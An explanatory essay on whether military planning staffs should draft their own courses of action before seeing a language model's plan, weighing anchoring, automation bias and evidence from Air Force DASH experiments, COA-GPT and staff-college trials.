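# Should military staffs resist anchoring when a language model's plans are better than their own?

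## The choice a planning staff faces

A military staff is the group of officers who analyse a mission, prepare plans for it and recommend one to the commander. Each candidate plan is called a course of action, and officers have traditionally spent many hours at a map working out several. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can now write a course of action in seconds, and in one Air Force test software produced workable plans more often than officers did. Staffs therefore have to decide whether to start from the model's plan or form their own before looking at it.

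Suppose it is two in the morning and the plans cell of an army division has to hand over a plan for a river crossing by six. The planners have been awake since the previous morning, and they have a crossing site, a rough order of march and an unsettled argument about the reserve. One of them gives the orders and the intelligence summary to a language model. A minute later they have a complete draft with two crossing sites, a timetable, tasks for the artillery, a waiting position for the reserve and a condition for releasing it. (A draft here means a course of action as first written, by the model or by the staff, before checking and revision.) It reads better than the planners' own work so far, and it may well be better. The chief of staff, who runs the staff's work, can tell the planners to spend the four hours checking and improving the model's draft, or to put it away, finish their own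 plan and compare the two at five.

### What a staff does, and where a model enters

Commanders have staffs because no one person can absorb everything that bears on a decision, from the state of the roads to intelligence that changes by the hour. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, explains that armies divide the information among staff officers, who each give their judgments to the commander.

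The U.S. Army's procedure for this is the military decision-making process. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply doctrine and critical thinking to a problem, and adds that staffs need time and training to get good at it. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists seven steps, which begin with receipt of the mission and end with the written order. The steps in between matter most here:

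- **Mission analysis.** The staff works out what it must do, with what, by when and against whom. For the river crossing that includes the number of bridging boats and the reach of the enemy's guns.
- **Course of action development.** The planners sketch different ways to get across.
- **Course of action analysis.** Officers play each plan against an opponent, move by move, to find where it breaks. This is the war-game.
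- **Comparison and decision.** The staff sets the plans side by side and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends everyone back to the map.

U.S. Army exercise observers estimate in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), an Army paper on planning in divisions, that a properly manned plans cell (officially nine people) needs about two days for the full planning cycle. They call it unrealistic to complete the process every day, especially for more than one course of action.

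A staff can use a language model at any of these steps. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Thad Weist and Skyler Kepley describe a trial of mission analysis at the Army's staff college. Fourteen students did the work by the usual method in about five hours. Two students with AI agents took two hours, including one spent setting up the agents, so they used four officer-hours instead of roughly seventy. Weist and Kepley found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but the agents could not draw maps. By their own rating, the resulting briefing was 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depend on visuals. The scale counts the human briefing as full marks, so it could not show whether the agents' briefing was better.

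Goecks and Waytowich's *COA-GPT* (2024) describes the best-known system for developing courses of action, which they built at the Army Research Laboratory. They put excerpts of military doctrine in the prompt along with the mission, so the model can propose courses of action without retraining. AI has also been tried in war-gaming: DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*, an official account from the staff college, reports that 32 students using an AI-enabled war-game completed nine turns in a day, compared with an average of about two in the dice-driven version.

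The closest real case to the chief of staff's second option is a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, describe it for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. In the twelfth hour, the plans officer talked through a defensive plan for twenty minutes while one AI tool transcribed him. Within half an hour, another had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. The brigade produced three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each, which the captains consider faster than most brigades.

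Even there, the staff had first used AI tools to pull tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and officers then validated and refined the result. If a tool had missed a constraint and the officers had missed it too, they could have drawn up the plan entirely on their own and still repeated the omission, because they had started from the tool's account of the problem.

### Anchoring, and three ways of working

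Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgment. Two people in a car are guessing how long the drive will take. One says three hours, and the other, who would otherwise have said four and a half, says three and a half. The pull has improved the second guess if the first speaker drives that road every week, but made it worse if she is thinking of a different town. Whether anchoring helps or harms depends on how good the first answer is, and it is fair to ask whether it should be called a bias when it helps.

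Anchoring differs from automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs. An officer who verifies every distance and unit name in the river-crossing draft and corrects all the mistakes has avoided automation bias, but she is still anchored if she never considers a third crossing site.

A staff can also become anchored on its own plan. The Army's exercise observers recommend that one cell hand its plan to another, partly because newcomers notice refinements that the original team misses after days on the same problem. So officers who are required to plan first can still anchor on their own answer, which helps only if that answer is good or at least wrong in different places from the model's.

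The chief of staff has three ways to arrange the work, and they differ a good deal in what they cost.

Under a **model-first** arrangement, the staff sees the model's draft before forming its own plan. Drafting takes about a minute, which leaves nearly all of the four hours for checking and revision. Checking and revising the draft takes far more work than producing it. At Fort Polk, the AI tools produced wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement), plausible names for control measures that did not exist, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated.

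**Staff-first** means that the staff commits to its own plan before it sees the model's draft, and may then revise. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step built into the work that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In the river-crossing case it might use three of the four hours, leaving one to compare the plans and repair the better one. It can also take time from subordinate units. Army staffs follow a rule that a headquarters takes one third of the available planning time and leaves two thirds to its subordinates. If 72 hours remain before an attack, the headquarters gets 24 and its subordinates get 48. A staff that has already used its 24 hours and wants three more for its own draft takes them from the units that have to make the crossing. The time needed depends on how much the staff has to commit to, and a sketch of the site, the main effort and the reserve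 would take much less than a full plan.

In the last arrangement, **independent combination**, the staff and the model work separately, and a fixed rule, or a person who has seen neither answer until then, settles any disagreements. The model adds no delay because it runs while the officers are planning. But the staff still has to write a full draft, and someone has to write the rule in advance or keep a competent officer out of the discussion, which is hard for a cell of nine. Whole plans are also harder to combine than two estimates of a marching time, because a plan with one crossing site can't be averaged with a plan that has two, and a mixture may be worse than either. Independent combination fits narrow questions best, such as which site to use or whether the fuel will last.

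### What the two sides claim

Those who would start from the model's draft argue that the quality of the final plan depends on where the staff started and how much time it had left to make improvements. If the model's drafts are better on average, a staff that sets them aside starts from a worse draft and has less time to fix it. On this view, the staff keeps its independence but produces worse plans, and its independence doesn't help the soldiers who carry them out.

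The Army's own observations lend this some weight. In most of the large exercises that its observers watch, divisions skip course of action analysis altogether, and a conceptual plan goes straight from the plans cell to publication. Hours saved on drafting could pay for the war-game that tired staffs leave out. The Fort Polk captains make a similar point about their own rotation, where the main benefit of the tools was time for the commander and staff to think. (They drew the line at letting AI write the courses of action, so they are allies of this side only up to a point.)

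In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions and take responsibility for the risk themselves. A chief of staff who accepts this has little more reason to commission an alternative to a qualified agent's plan than to a trusted major's plan.

The reply is that average quality is the wrong measure, or at least not the only one. Some of the best evidence for this is in Nichols's own article, which cites task results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. When abilities are that uneven, a good average is little help in spotting a bad draft.

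Other risks would not appear in a score for any single plan. If many staffs use the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same problem (correlated errors). An opponent who knows how the model tends to plan can prepare for it or feed it decoys and false signals, a danger the *War on the Rocks* article raises. Officers who seldom write plans may lose the ability to write them, and then to judge them (deskilling). When a plan fails, it may be unclear who is accountable for a choice that no officer remembers making.

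Weist and Kepley also object that a coherent machine text can hide trade-offs that a human staff would have exposed by arguing. This closely fits the river crossing, where the planners were still arguing about the reserve. The model's draft settled the matter in one line, and a new reader might not notice that it had been in dispute. Weist and Kepley believe that human validation and training deal with this problem, but their experiment cannot show that they do, because it compared two finished briefings and did not test how well officers find the faults in a machine's draft.

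Both sides could agree that the model's drafts are better on average and still disagree about whether the staff should write its own draft first. That depends on whether the staff's draft reveals anything that careful checking of the model's draft would miss. If it doesn't, drafting first only takes longer, so the chief of staff needs to know how much the extra hours add.

### The tools in 2026

Planners in the Pentagon's workforce no longer need a special system to face this choice. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to Nichols. In August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil to the platform for work that includes document-heavy planning and logistics, War on the Rocks reports. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) found AI tools in place at the general staff level but a gap at lower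 tactical echelons. The brigade at Fort Polk is at least one exception to that gap.

COA-GPT has moved from a research paper to a field experiment. It was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory describes the work in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory says it aims to cut planning from "days or hours to seconds", and leaders can show the software what they want by drawing on a shared map. The programme's manager, Amar Marathe, says that the Army is not replacing soldiers with AI. The laboratory calls the system a testbed and gives no figures in its announcement on how good the plans were.

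The Pentagon's Agent Network is the larger programme, but it is less closely connected to planning staffs than some descriptions suggest. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". According to the release, the network does not select or strike targets on its own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Most of the release concerns targeting, but the department's AI strategy gives the network a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Officials at the launch on 25 June also spoke of agents that recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches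 Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

Scale AI promises more from Thunderforge, a planning system it is developing. Writing for the company in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) say the system's agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action, though this is a vendor's description of what it intends to build.

Neither the Army Research Laboratory nor the Department of War says in its announcements whether officers should plan before or after they see the machine's options. The laboratory says it still has to study, among other subjects, how generative AI will affect the duties of planning staffs and what thinking skills those staffs will need.

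## Testing whether the model's drafts are better

Starting from the model's draft makes sense only if that draft is usually better than the one the staff would have written. The most direct public evidence comes from three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that the U.S. Air Force held in Las Vegas in April, July and September 2025. In each, programmers from industry and the Air Force built software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the results with what people produced unaided.

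### The three DASH experiments

DASH-1 dealt with an early step in a decision, working out which actions, such as striking an enemy vehicle or refuelling a friendly aircraft, are possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian personnel ran through one scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with the new tools. An official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that decisions were seven times faster with the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

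Those are mostly gains in quantity. Software that answers more problems will get more of them right even if it is no more accurate, and the colonel in charge said that machine errors were comparable to human ones. Some of the speed may have come from practice, since Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* also reports that the unaided run came first.

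In DASH-2 the crews had to match weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on a visit to the event, describes 45-minute simulations in which programmers often sat next to the battle managers. The available weapons included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and space systems, and one sergeant said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

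Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). People usually quote these figures, but some of the machine's plans would not have worked, and the faults were subtle. For example, he told The War Zone that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

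The official account is more favourable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" after only two weeks of development. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single correction to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

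Claude and the press release can both be right, because hurried people choose unsuitable weapons too. But equal error rates do not mean equal work for whoever checks the plans. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, or about ninety for each problem. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager might look only at the first few, but the Air Force has not published how often those were sound. The checker may also need the weather forecast to see that an infrared weapon is unsuitable.

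The tasks in DASH-3 came closest to a planning staff's job. American, Canadian and British personnel and seven software teams, six of them from industry, worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

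### What the 97 per cent measures

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The data is probably the most important one for a headquarters. Everyone received about twenty pages of briefing material, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the best tool had standardised all of it beforehand, including the written passages. A plans cell working overnight has no vendor to do this, and its intelligence summary may contradict its map. Less tidy data had caused trouble in DASH-2. A captain told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

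The human score of 48 per cent is probably lower than a division's planners would achieve with troops and ground they know. Ohlund's team deliberately took the participants outside their normal training, gave them an hour for problems that spanned several services, and kept them under pressure. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use.

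But the problems and the data were new to the software as well, and staffs at war also face problems they have not trained for. So the 48 per cent may be a reasonable guide to how officers plan when time is short and the problem is unfamiliar, even if it is a poor guide to what they can do with four hours and a river they know. The chief of staff needs to know which situation is closer to the unit's own.

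Choosing the best-scoring tool also inflates the software's result. Suppose that six tools each have a true viability rate of 85 per cent and each produce twenty plans. The best of the six will score about 94 per cent on average, by luck, but a headquarters that buys that tool should expect 85 per cent from it. The Air Force has not said how many plans its figure is based on or how the other tools scored, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the 97 per cent is due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the software's whole lead over the humans, which is very large.

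Viability, the measure used to judge the plans, means that a force could carry out the plan within its limits of fuel, time, forces and weapons. A viable plan could still lose. For example, a plan to cross a river where the enemy has massed his guns is viable if the boats are available, the roads can take the traffic and the timetable works. "Tactically valid" implies a higher standard, but the published accounts do not define the phrase or describe any test of the plans against an opponent who fought back. Organisers also added the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include them.

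The published accounts also do not establish that the best tool was a language model. Henley mentions language models when discussing hallucinations (confident inventions), which the organisers say they did not observe, but she does not identify the technology behind the winning tool. In *air force ai shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund includes "agentic workflows, large language models" among the technologies of the 2025 experiments, and a colleague adds machine learning and "solid coding". *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, from the Turkish business outlet Ekonomim, describes a similar mixture. The best tool may have been a language model, a conventional program that searches through routes and fuel loads, or a combination of the two. A route-finding program and a chatbot make different mistakes, so an officer who cites DASH-3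 in favour of a chatbot's river-crossing plan may be relying on a result from a different kind of software.

Ohlund himself said that none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of thirteen steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. The 97 per cent score is for what the machine wrote, before any officer had revised it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her account is encouraging for the model-first side, but she was only one participant and had no staff-first arrangement to compare it with.

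Later experiments have not yet filled the gaps. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools so that one identified what needed attention, another matched it with weapons or other capabilities, and a third wrote the courses of action. A captain says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund said data analysis was still under way, and the article gives no viability figures. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* says researchers collected workload data but also gives no measure of plan quality.

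### What the staff colleges and a computer game add

In the 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College tried a language model in more ordinary planning, giving a small number of students access to it during four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) describe the results in *Human-Machine Planning*, drawing on surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the model most in mission analysis and less in later steps, although those who kept using it reported better answers.

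They also used it more outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when his role in the exercise was logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who asked the model for help often found its answers redundant.

The college's surveys don't show whether the model was useful to experts, because the college did not grade the plans. An expert may have found an answer redundant because she would have written the same thing, in which case the draft was as good as hers and took less time. The answer may also have been redundant because it contained only what a beginner knows, which would make it worse than hers.

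How the students used the tool is more troubling than their opinions. They knew that language models invent things, and they responded by using the tool where they knew least, which is also where they were least likely to notice an invention. The artillery officer could have caught a wrong range for a howitzer more easily than a wrong rate of fuel consumption for a supply column. In DASH-3, too, the best tool had its large advantage on problems outside the officers' training. The drafts may therefore help most on the problems where the staff is worst at checking them, so a headquarters needs separate scores for problems inside and outside its officers' specialties.

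Weist and Kepley, who ran the mission-analysis trial, wrote *Accelerating Decision-Making* in Small Wars Journal with Braxton Musgrove. It describes a trial at the Army's staff college in which a model umpired a war-game instead of writing courses of action. The model estimated each side's losses after every move, with Army doctrine and the scenario's orders in its reference material.

In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy ones. The model left the friendly force at 75 per cent of its strength and the enemy at 40 per cent. The officers thought this far too optimistic. They asked for the reasoning and found that the model had counted the artillery and air support as fully available, as the scenario allowed. The officers had assumed, without noticing, that this support would have little effect. They reran the turn with both kinds of support reduced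 to marginal effect, and the friendly force fell to 55 per cent.

The exchange clearly helped the staff, because it exposed an unspoken assumption. The reruns also show that the model's estimates move in a sensible direction when the support changes. Weist, Kepley and Musgrove say the reruns proved the model's logic sound, but that claim is too strong, because there was no independent result to check whether 75 per cent was right.

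The same trial also suggested that a detailed prompt can bias the model's results. For the first plan, the officers described every friendly action in detail, and the model repeatedly favoured the friendly side, so they often had to step in. For the second, they ran two copies of the model in parallel, one with the detailed prompt and one with only the main effort and key tasks. They found the results from the shorter prompt far more realistic, though they were relying on their own judgment, which had been wrong about the artillery. A model that writes a plan and then umpires it from a full description of friendly actions could make its own plan look better than it is.

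In an older test, from 2024, Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert. They ran it with GPT-4-Turbo and a related model that could read images. The mission, set in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, was to cross a river with four bridges. A plan gained ten points for each unit that got across and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost or sent back over a bridge. After human feedback, the best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below the expert's.

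The comparison was uneven in several ways. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each one a single order at the start, which may explain why its plans led to heavier friendly losses. On the other hand, the enemy ground forces moved to fixed defensive positions and the enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol, so the test did not include an opposing commander who changes his mind. The feedback was also quite specific, down to which aircraft should attack which target. Because COA-GPT scored close to the expert despite heavier losses, a headquarters should look at more than one number.

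Another test gave battalion scenarios written by senior military professionals to a commercial planning platform from Palantir, which used a model adapted to military manuals. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* reports that the platform produced effective plans for some scenarios but also misread data and gave inconsistent outputs. A staff that tries such a tool once may therefore get a better or worse plan the next time.

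### Tired planners and tired checkers

Fatigue could strengthen the case for the model's draft, since software doesn't need sleep. DASH-3 provides some evidence about overload. According to Breaking Defense, people often forgot or misremembered the new material when they had to act on it, while the best tools retained all of it. But the crews faced unfamiliar problems and time pressure together, so the experiment cannot show how much each hurt their performance. Neither the DASH accounts nor those from the two colleges compare rested officers with officers who have been awake for twenty hours.

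They also leave open whether fatigue harms checking as much as drafting. A tired officer may check better than she writes, because she can work through the distances, fuel and timings in a draft she already has. She may also check worse, because nothing in a smooth text prompts her to stop, and she has to remember the weather report to see that an infrared weapon is the wrong choice. If drafting suffers more, a tired staff should favour the model's draft. If checking suffers as much or more, the staff is less able to catch the model's mistakes when it most wants to rely on the model. The chief of staff has to measure how fatigue affects both tasks in their own staff.

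### A test that a headquarters can run

The division can start by taking test problems from its own past exercises, which contain crossings, withdrawals and reliefs of one unit by another, along with the orders and intelligence that the planners had at the time. Unpublished exercises are better than famous battles, which may be in the model's training data. For each problem, the staff writes a plan in the time it would have in a real operation, and an ordinary staff officer gets one from the model. That officer should use the unit's usual prompt and untidy data, and nobody should improve either after seeing the results. She should run the model several times to see how much the quality of its drafts varies, but only the first draft should count toward the score, because a hurried staff would use that one.

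The graders should be experienced planners from outside the division and the vendor, and they should not know who wrote which plan. A model's draft may be recognisable from its even prose and its lack of a good map, so a clerk should put both plans into the same template and have the same person draw the graphics for both. Two graders then score each plan separately, first checking its viability item by item and then judging how well it would hold up against the enemy. For some of the plans, an officer should test that judgment by playing the enemy and trying to win.

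Each staff should work on some problems rested and on others at the end of a long exercise. Half the staffs should start rested and half tired, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of sleep. The tired officers should also get drafts in which the organisers have planted faults, such as a bridge that cannot carry a tank or a convoy that arrives after the attack. The organisers count how many faults the officers find and how many sound items they reject. This measures discrimination, the ability to tell the model's good drafts from its bad ones. Comparing these scores with the same officers' rested scores shows whether their checking gets worse along with their drafting.

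Some problems should come with damaged data, such as missing reports, old enemy positions, or two units under the same name. An enemy may also plant false reports, which is a harder test. If the model scores 90 per cent on clean files and 60 on damaged ones, the division will know that the model does much worse with bad data. DASH-3 could not have shown this because its briefing was carefully prepared.

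The results should cover the worst plans as well as the average. The staff and the model might each produce viable plans 85 per cent of the time but fail in different ways. If the staff's failures were mostly late convoys, which a phone call can fix, and several of the model's sent the bridging column to a bank too steep for its trucks, a commander would prefer the staff's plans. The graders should record how much damage each fault would do and how easy it would be to repair in time, and the division should look separately at the worst tenth of plans from each source.

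The division should also record the scores for each problem. To calculate what a separate staff draft adds, it needs to know whether the staff succeeds on problems where the model fails, and two overall percentages will not show that.

### How many plans are enough

Suppose that 70 per cent of the staff's plans are really viable and 85 per cent of the model's. The usual formula gives the number of plans needed from each side:

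n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two viability rates, 0.70 and 0.85. The 7.85 comes from accepting the conventional 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none and requiring the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting this one if it exists. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.3375 ÷ 0.0225, or about 118, so the test needs roughly 120 plans from the division's staff and 120 from the model.

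Most headquarters would probably try twenty plans from each side. If the model then got 17 right and the staff 14, the gap would be the expected 15 percentage points, but the margin of error would be about 25 points either way. The model could be 40 points better, or the staff 10 points better. Ten or a dozen plans from each side would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in DASH-3, but distinguishing 80 per cent right from 85 per cent would take about 900 from each.

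The 120 problems have to be different from one another. Ten versions of one river crossing mostly repeat the same successes and mistakes, so they provide much less evidence than ten different crossings. The fifty simulations of each version of COA-GPT, for instance, came from only five plans in one scenario. Giving the staff and the model the same problems reduces the number needed, because they will often succeed or fail together. If only the model succeeds on 20 per cent of the problems and only the staff on 5 per cent, about 85 problems are enough.

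At four hours a plan, 120 problems would take a staff 480 hours, which no division can spare. At the 19 minutes people took in DASH-3, the same problems would take 38 hours. So a single headquarters can realistically test short, narrow questions, such as where to cross or whether the fuel will last, and several divisions can pool their results on complete plans. Testing whether the model's lead is 15 points larger over tired staffs than over rested ones takes about four times as many plans in all as testing for a 15-point lead.

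Rare catastrophic plans are even harder to rule out. If the graders find none among 120 plans from the model, the true rate could still be as high as one in forty. The division can learn more about these failures by adding problems the model is likely to handle badly, as long as it leaves those scores out of the average.

The result holds for the model, prompt and data that the division tested. When the vendor changes the model, the division can rerun the same problems in an afternoon and mix the new drafts with some of the old staff plans, so that the graders still don't know which is which. The division should hold back some problems that nobody has used to adjust the prompt, or the score will rise without the drafts getting better.

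## Whether starting from a better draft is a bias

Psychologists often call anchoring a bias. The word fits when the starting point is unrelated to the question, but it is harder to justify when the starting point is a good answer, as the model's river-crossing draft may be.

### Anchors with and without information

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 estimated the percentage at 25, and those who saw 65 estimated it at 45. The number on the wheel was unrelated to the right answer, so its influence could only be a mistake.

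Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, contrasts this experiment with the case of a house buyer who starts from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adds something for a fourth bedroom. The neighbour's price contains information, and the buyer's only mistake is adjusting too little.

A model's draft is a relevant starting point because the model wrote it from the orders and the intelligence summary. Some of its details may still be arbitrary. For example, the draft may put the first boats in the water at 04:15 only because a timetable needs some figure. Officers who then argue about 04:00 and 04:30 are adjusting from a number with no reason behind it.

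### How much weight advice deserves

Researchers measure the pull of advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them the advice and asking again. The **weight of advice** is the share of the gap that people close:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose the movement officer thinks the bridging trucks need 4 hours to reach the river. The model's draft allows 5 hours, and she settles on 4 hours 15 minutes. She has moved 15 of the 60 minutes between her estimate and the draft's, so her weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the draft and 1 if she adopted its figure.

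The right weight depends on who is usually closer to the truth. If neither the officer nor the model consistently runs long or short, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the model is

w = s² ÷ (s² + m²)

where s is the typical size of the staff's error and m the typical size of the model's (strictly, the standard deviations). If both are usually 40 minutes out, the best weight is 0.5. If the model is usually only 20 minutes out, it rises to 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 0.8, and the officer should settle on 4 hours 48 minutes. If the model is usually 80 minutes out, the best weight falls to 0.2. An officer who gives 0.25 to a model twice as accurate as she is has anchored too little.

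The best weight changes when the officer and the model share errors. If she and the better model rely on the same road map, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model in this example is 1, so her own estimate adds nothing.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. The figure was about 45 per cent when the advice came from an algorithm, and 54 per cent among family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. By a similar measure, people gave Tversky and Kahneman's rigged wheel a weight of about 36 per cent, since a 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in their answers. That is about as much weight as people usually give an adviser, so a moderate weight doesn't prove that someone has judged the advice well.

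The measure suits estimates of march times and fuel better than whole plans, which can't be averaged. It also requires officers to make their own estimate first, and a staff that starts from the model's draft never does. To learn how strongly the drafts influence officers, the chief of staff would have to ask some of them for their own figures before showing them the draft.

### Following an AI that is supposed to be 85 per cent accurate

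Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments on anchoring to AI for *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020; journal version 2022). They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw facts about each student, such as past performance, along with an AI's prediction.

Collins reports that the researchers told the workers the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose 15 training examples on which it performed that well. Its real accuracy on the test data was 66.5 per cent. The researchers also reversed eight of its predictions for the 36 cases in the main task, which left it right 58 per cent of the time.

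Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. Those with 25 seconds rejected the reversed predictions more often, and Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time weakens an anchor. This evidence is rather thin because, as Collins points out, the result barely reaches statistical significance and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

For the second experiment they trained the AI without three facts that the workers could see: how long a student studied, how long they socialised, and whether they were enrolled in educational support. They again told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, though its true accuracy was about 60 per cent. One group worked without the AI. The others had between 10 and 25 seconds with its prediction, and some groups got more time when the AI's confidence was low.

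People working alone did better than every group that saw the AI's prediction when the AI was wrong, and markedly worse when it was right. Overall, the groups performed about equally because the AI was roughly as good as the workers.

Rastogi and colleagues attribute the losses on wrong predictions to anchoring bias. Collins objects that the workers had good reason to follow an AI they believed to be 85 per cent accurate, since the researchers had told them so and the training examples had confirmed it. He also notes that every arrangement that made people less likely to accept a wrong prediction also made them less likely to accept a right one.

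The researchers' definition of anchoring supports him. They count people as anchored when they give the AI's output more weight than it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a worker's own reading of the facts favours "fail" by three to one, and the AI predicts "pass". If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, its prediction favours "pass" by 5.7 to one (0.85 ÷ 0.15), which outweighs her evidence, so she should follow it. At 60 per cent accuracy, the prediction favours "pass" by only 1.5 to one, and she should trust herself.

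A worker who believes the 85 per cent figure and applies the rule perfectly therefore has no bias. Yet she gives the AI more than four times the weight that its true accuracy warrants, on the logarithmic scale that Rastogi and colleagues use. The experiment shows how much harm a false accuracy figure can do, but it can't show that the workers reasoned badly from the figure they had.

Collins's second observation matters more for a headquarters. If a model picks the right site in 85 of 100 choices between two sites, a procedure that makes officers reject a tenth of the model's advice, good and bad alike, prevents 1.5 mistakes and causes 8.5. To break even, the procedure would have to make them reject wrong advice at least 5.7 times as readily as right advice. The required ratio is lower for whole plans, because a staff that rejects a sound draft may write another sound plan. But if the model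 is good, a procedure that makes officers more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad will usually do harm.

### Where the objection fails

An accuracy figure can go out of date when the vendor changes the model, the enemy jams half the reports, or the staff asks for a withdrawal plan when the tests covered only crossings. An officer who still relies on the old 85 per cent is reasoning correctly from a false premise, but the trucks will still be late. Warning her about anchoring would do little to help. Someone in the headquarters has to keep the figure current for each kind of problem and give the model less weight where nobody has tested it.

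The objection also justifies only the weight people give the model's answer, not a failure to look further. If an engineer has phoned to say that the far bank is flooded, the model's good average is no reason to ignore a report it never received. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, workers had three facts that the AI lacked, yet with its help they did no better than the AI alone or people working alone. Some may have stopped looking once they saw a prediction. The experiment can't show whether they did, because it recorded only whether workers agreed with the AI. As Collins says, a worker who defers and a worker who adjusts too little can give the same answer.

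A third difficulty is that reading order can affect people's judgment even though it has no bearing on which source is right. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products with customer reviews and AI summaries of the kind Amazon displays. The summaries changed people's opinions more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Part of this is reasonable, since a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews. But the researchers altered some summaries to contradict the reviews, and the first source still anchored people's judgment. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful even where the summaries had influenced them more, so planners who are sure that a draft hasn't swayed them may be wrong.

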